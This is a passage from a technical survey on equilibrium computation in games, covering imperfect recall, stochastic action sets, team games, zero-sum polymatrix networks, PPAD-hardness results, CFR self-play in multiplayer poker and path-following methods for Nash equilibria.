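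For any $p$, each clause comes up with probability $(p(1-p))^k$, which is at most $4^{-k}=1/m^2$. She can therefore earn $1/m$ on average if some assignment of truth values satisfies all $m$ clauses, and at most $(m-1)/m^2$ otherwise. Deciding whether she can earn $1/m$ on average is thus as hard as deciding whether such an assignment exists.

Without perfect recall, a two-player zero-sum game may also have no equilibrium in behavioural plans, and Hansen and colleagues showed that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

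### Harmless forgetting and random actions

A player can safely forget information that has no bearing on the rest of the game. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact for tree games in which only a random subset of a player's actions is available at each information set. In backgammon, for example, the dice determine the legal moves. A player with perfect recall would remember every subset she has seen, so the number of information sets can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. But if the subsets are independent, remembering earlier ones doesn't help her, and she can merge the information sets that differ only in those subsets.

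Several sequences now lead to a merged information set $h$, yet its equation remains linear:

$$\sum_a x_{h,a}=\sum_{\sigma}x_\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the sequences leading to $h$. A poker player who forgets her card needs separate weights for calling with a Jack and calling with a King, because the payoffs differ. Here the later payoffs don't depend on which sequence led to $h$, so only the total weight matters. Schwarz and colleagues call the resulting polytope a DAG-plex, because its branches can rejoin and form a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree.

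That still leaves many possible subsets at each information set. A shorter description keeps the sequences of the original game and asks which vectors the player can achieve on average. Suppose that a defender chooses H or T, and an attacker who doesn't see this choice picks H or T twice. The attacker wins 1 if both his picks differ from the defender's choice, and loses 1 otherwise. Normally he picks at random and then repeats himself, and the value is 0. If T is unavailable half the time at his second pick, his weights must also satisfy

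$$x_{HT}\le\tfrac12x_H,\qquad x_{TT}\le\tfrac12x_T .$$

Starting with T is now risky, because a forced switch to H always loses. In equilibrium, the attacker starts with H a third of the time, the defender chooses H two thirds of the time, and the attacker loses 1/3 on average.

In general, a player must choose from a given set of actions at least as often as only actions in that set are available. Each set of actions gives one such linear inequality, so the number of inequalities can be exponential. CAT-CFR, Schwarz and colleagues' version of CFR, avoids writing them out by using random samples of the available actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most $16\sqrt T$ times the number of her sequences in the original game. A second procedure then finds a positive weight for each sequence, and the player chooses among the available actions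 in proportion to these weights.

The convergence theorems cover only two players, but the reduction extends to networks. The achievable vectors form a convex subset of the ordinary treeplex, and the expected payoffs are still bilinear, so the restricted zero-sum property holds for these vectors too. However, a short list of linear constraints no longer describes each player's plans.

### Teams with private information

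Perfect recall can also fail when one player represents several people. Suppose two partners share their winnings, hold one private card each and play against a common opponent. If we treat them as one player, that player knows the first partner's card when the first partner moves but has forgotten it when the second partner moves.

If the partners can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk during play, they do best to draw a pair of pure plans together at random, since independent behavioural plans can't reproduce the correlation. *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies the resulting solution, called a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. It cites a proof that computing this equilibrium is FNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding solutions to problems in NP.

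One remedy is to let a coordinator play for the team, seeing only what both partners know. She gives the partner whose turn it is an instruction covering each possible card, such as "bet with the King, otherwise check". She never sees the partners' private cards, so she has nothing to forget, and the result is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. But the number of instructions grows exponentially with the number of possible cards. If a partner has two actions, there are $2^3=8$ instructions for three possible cards and $2^{13}=8{,}192$ for thirteen.

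Qiu and colleagues let the coordinator decide for one possible card at a time, so the number of choices is the number of cards times the number of actions. They report speed-ups of 168 to 694 times over earlier methods on four versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker. Their claim to avoid exponential growth in general is doubtful, because if an exact conversion always produced a two-player game of polynomial size with perfect recall, linear programming would solve an FNP-hard problem in polynomial time. Their coordinator also knows only the card of the partner she is representing, so she seems to forget one partner's card when she decides for the other.

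### A third player who absorbs the imbalance

Many of the problems outside zero-sum networks are PPAD-complete, so they have no known polynomial-time algorithm. PPAD-complete problems are computationally equivalent to finding a fixed point of a continuous function built from addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants, where Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020), in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard*, attribute this characterisation to Etessami and Yannakakis.

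Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Cai and Daskalakis point out that three-player zero-sum games are therefore just as hard, since we can turn any two-player game into one by adding a third player whose payoff cancels out the other two. For example, suppose two friends each win 1 if they choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. Add a third player who has no choices and loses 2 whenever the friends match. The payoffs now always sum to zero, but the friends still face the same game.

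The reduction fails here because the third player's loss depends on both friends' choices at once, and $R$ has entries only for pairs of players. He could split his loss between two edges only if it were a function of one friend's choice plus a function of the other's. The losses for HH and TT would then have the same sum as those for HT and TH, but here the sums are 4 and 0.

### Networks that play for several rounds

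The same problem can arise in Markov games, where the players meet over several rounds and their actions influence the next state. Each round may be a zero-sum network, but if the next state depends on all the players' actions jointly, so do their expected future payoffs, and those payoffs no longer split into a sum over pairs of players.

The payoffs do split if each player's action influences the next state separately. For example, a die might select one player each round, whose action alone decides where the game goes next. A player's expected future payoff is then a sum of terms that each depend on one person's action, and we can add each term to an edge, as in the networks that Ma studied. (This may require new edges between players who didn't previously meet.)

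If the number of rounds is fixed, we can solve the last round first, for every possible state. We then use its equilibrium payoffs as the future payoffs in the round before, and repeat this back to the first round. Each step is a linear programme for a one-shot zero-sum network game.

If the game can go on forever, there is no last round from which to work backward. In a two-player zero-sum game with discounted future payoffs, repeating the backward step from any initial guess of the state values converges to the true values. This argument doesn't carry over to games on networks, because their equilibrium payoffs need not be unique.

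### Games that are almost zero-sum networks

A game may split into pairs only approximately. MacQueen and Wright measure its distance from a constant-sum network as the smallest $\delta$ for which some such network gives every player, in every outcome, a payoff within $\delta$ of her original payoff.

An exact equilibrium of that network is a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the original game, because a player's payoff from deviating can be up to $\delta$ higher in the original game than in the network, and her payoff from not deviating can be up to $\delta$ lower.

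MacQueen and Wright are interested in self-play, where a learning algorithm trains against copies of itself in the original game. If the $n$ players have no regret, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with the history of play as the mediator. In the network, a player could gain at most $2\delta$ by ignoring that mediator. If the players randomise independently, one player could gain up to $n$ times as much by deviating, or $2n\delta$. Returning to the original game adds another $2\delta$ to this bound, so the independent plans form a $2(n+1)\delta$-equilibrium.

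They also extend their earlier guarantee against opponents who change their plans. A player with $d$ edges falls short of her equilibrium payoff by at most

$$d\gamma+2\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is again the most that a player could gain by deviating on a single edge. This $\gamma$ must now hold for all $2n\delta$-equilibria of the network, not only for exact ones.

The bound can be useless for a whole game but still informative about the part that good players use. In the game Bad Card, one of three players has a bad card and the other two have good ones. If the player with the bad card calls, she wins $\beta$ when both opponents fold and loses $\beta$ otherwise. In a pairwise game, her payoffs when both opponents call and when both fold would add up to the same total as her payoffs in the two cases where only one calls. The actual totals are 0 and $-2\beta$, so any pairwise approximation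 must get some payoff wrong by at least $\beta/2$. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and without it the game is exactly a constant-sum network.

MacQueen and Wright looked for the same effect in a three-player version of Leduc poker. They ran CFR⁺ 900 times from random starting points, in 30 batches of 30, and fitted a network to the plans in each batch. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, so with two opponents the guarantee is about $2\times0.004+2\times0.009=0.026$. They also measured the most a player lost when her opponents' plans came from other runs in the batch. The guarantee was between 1.9 and 3.1 times this loss, so it isn't especially loose.

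The plans themselves were close to equilibrium, since no player could gain more than 0.013 by switching plans. An earlier study by Abou Risk and Szafron had found a figure of 0.130 for CFR, and researchers had concluded that CFR doesn't approximate equilibria well in this game. When MacQueen and Wright ran plain CFR, the figure was at most 0.017.

These measurements cover opponents trained by the same algorithm, so they provide little evidence about an opponent who plays very differently. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold'em also resembles a zero-sum network among the strategies good players use, which would explain why self-play works there, but the game is too large for them to check. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where separately trained players often misunderstand each other, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher.

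### Networks that are not zero-sum

If payoffs come from pairs but do not sum to zero, the symmetric equilibria of the representatives' game are still exactly the Nash equilibria of the network. But they become hard to find. The gap of $x$ is now

$$\max_{y\in X}\;y^\top Rx-x^\top Rx,$$

and the last term, which used to be zero, is quadratic in $x$. Minimising the gap is no longer a linear programme.

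A simple network doesn't help much. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if the network is a tree and each player has at most twenty actions, or if it is a single line and each player has at most four hundred. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, finding even a 1/48-equilibrium of a network is PPAD-complete when every player has only two actions. The best polynomial-time algorithm they cite for general networks guarantees an approximation slightly worse than a 1/2-equilibrium.

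It seems natural to hope that a network is easy if every edge is a contest. A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever a change of mixed strategies makes one player better off, it makes the other worse off. Every such game is a zero-sum game in which someone has multiplied each player's payoffs by a positive factor and added a constant. With two players this makes no difference to the equilibria. In a network, a player's factor may vary between her edges, which changes how much each game matters to her. Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding an equilibrium is then PPAD-complete. (If each player had the same factor on all her edges, we could divide it out and recover a zero-sum network.)

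The proof uses the fact that two strictly competitive games can sum to a coordination game, in which both players always get the same payoff. Let $A$ be any payoff matrix. In the first game, player $u$ receives $2A$ and player $v$ receives $-A$. In the second, $u$ receives $-A$ and $v$ receives $2A$. If each player uses the same strategy in both games, each receives $A$ in total.

A network has only one edge between two players, so Cai and Daskalakis give every player a twin. A helper plays zero-sum games with very large payoffs against both twins. If one twin used her first action more often than the other twin did, the helper's best reply would lower her payoff from that action so much that she would never use it, which is a contradiction. So the twins must randomise in the same way. The helper may still give one twin an incentive to use an action, but it then gives the other an equal incentive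 to avoid it, so the twins' shared strategy must be a best reply to the rest of the network.

Each twin of $u$ now plays the first game with one twin of $v$ and the second game with the other. Since the twins of $v$ behave identically, the payoffs of the two games add up to those of the coordination game, although no pair of players shares more than one edge.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in networks that mix zero-sum edges with coordination edges. Any two-player game with payoff matrices $B$ and $C$, indexed by the same rows and columns, is the sum of a coordination game in which both players receive $(B+C)/2$ and a zero-sum game in which they receive $(B-C)/2$ and $(C-B)/2$. Twins again let us put the two parts on separate edges. The problem remains PPAD-complete even if the players form three groups of friends, with coordination games inside each group and zero-sum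 games between groups.

If all the edges are coordination games, a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists. Whenever a player improves her own payoff, her neighbours gain the same amount in total, so the sum of all payoffs rises. The improvements must eventually stop, though this can take exponentially many steps. Cai and Daskalakis showed that finding a pure equilibrium of such a network is complete for PLS, a class of problems about finding local optima. In 2011, they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a mixed equilibrium.

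### Following a path to an equilibrium

The sequence form is still useful for games that are neither zero-sum nor pairwise, because it keeps the equations short. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, uses it for tree games with perfect recall and any number of players. The method starts with an easy artificial game and gradually changes it into the real one.

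Choose a starting vector $x^0$ with positive weights for each player. In the artificial game with parameter $t$, a player maximises

$$(1-t)\,(\text{her expected payoff})+t\sum_\sigma\left(x^0_\sigma\ln x_\sigma-x_\sigma\right),$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the sequences after which she has no further moves. At $t=1$ her payoff in the real game doesn't matter, and her only best choice is $x^0$. As $t$ falls towards 0, the real payoffs take over, while the logarithm keeps every weight positive along the way. Hou proves that, after almost any sufficiently small perturbation of the equations, a smooth path leads from $x^0$ to a Nash equilibrium of the real game.

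The method finds a single equilibrium, whereas the linear programme for a zero-sum network describes them all. A two-player game among Hou's tests has equilibria with payoffs (11, 3), (4, 7/3) and (4, 3/2), so both players' payoffs depend on which one the path reaches.

Hou tested two variants of the method on random games, twenty of each size. On one family of four-player games, both variants solved every game, with median times of up to about five and a half minutes. On the largest three-player games, with a problem dimension of 385, the median time was about 17 minutes, and the two variants failed to finish within the limits on 15% and 25% of the games.
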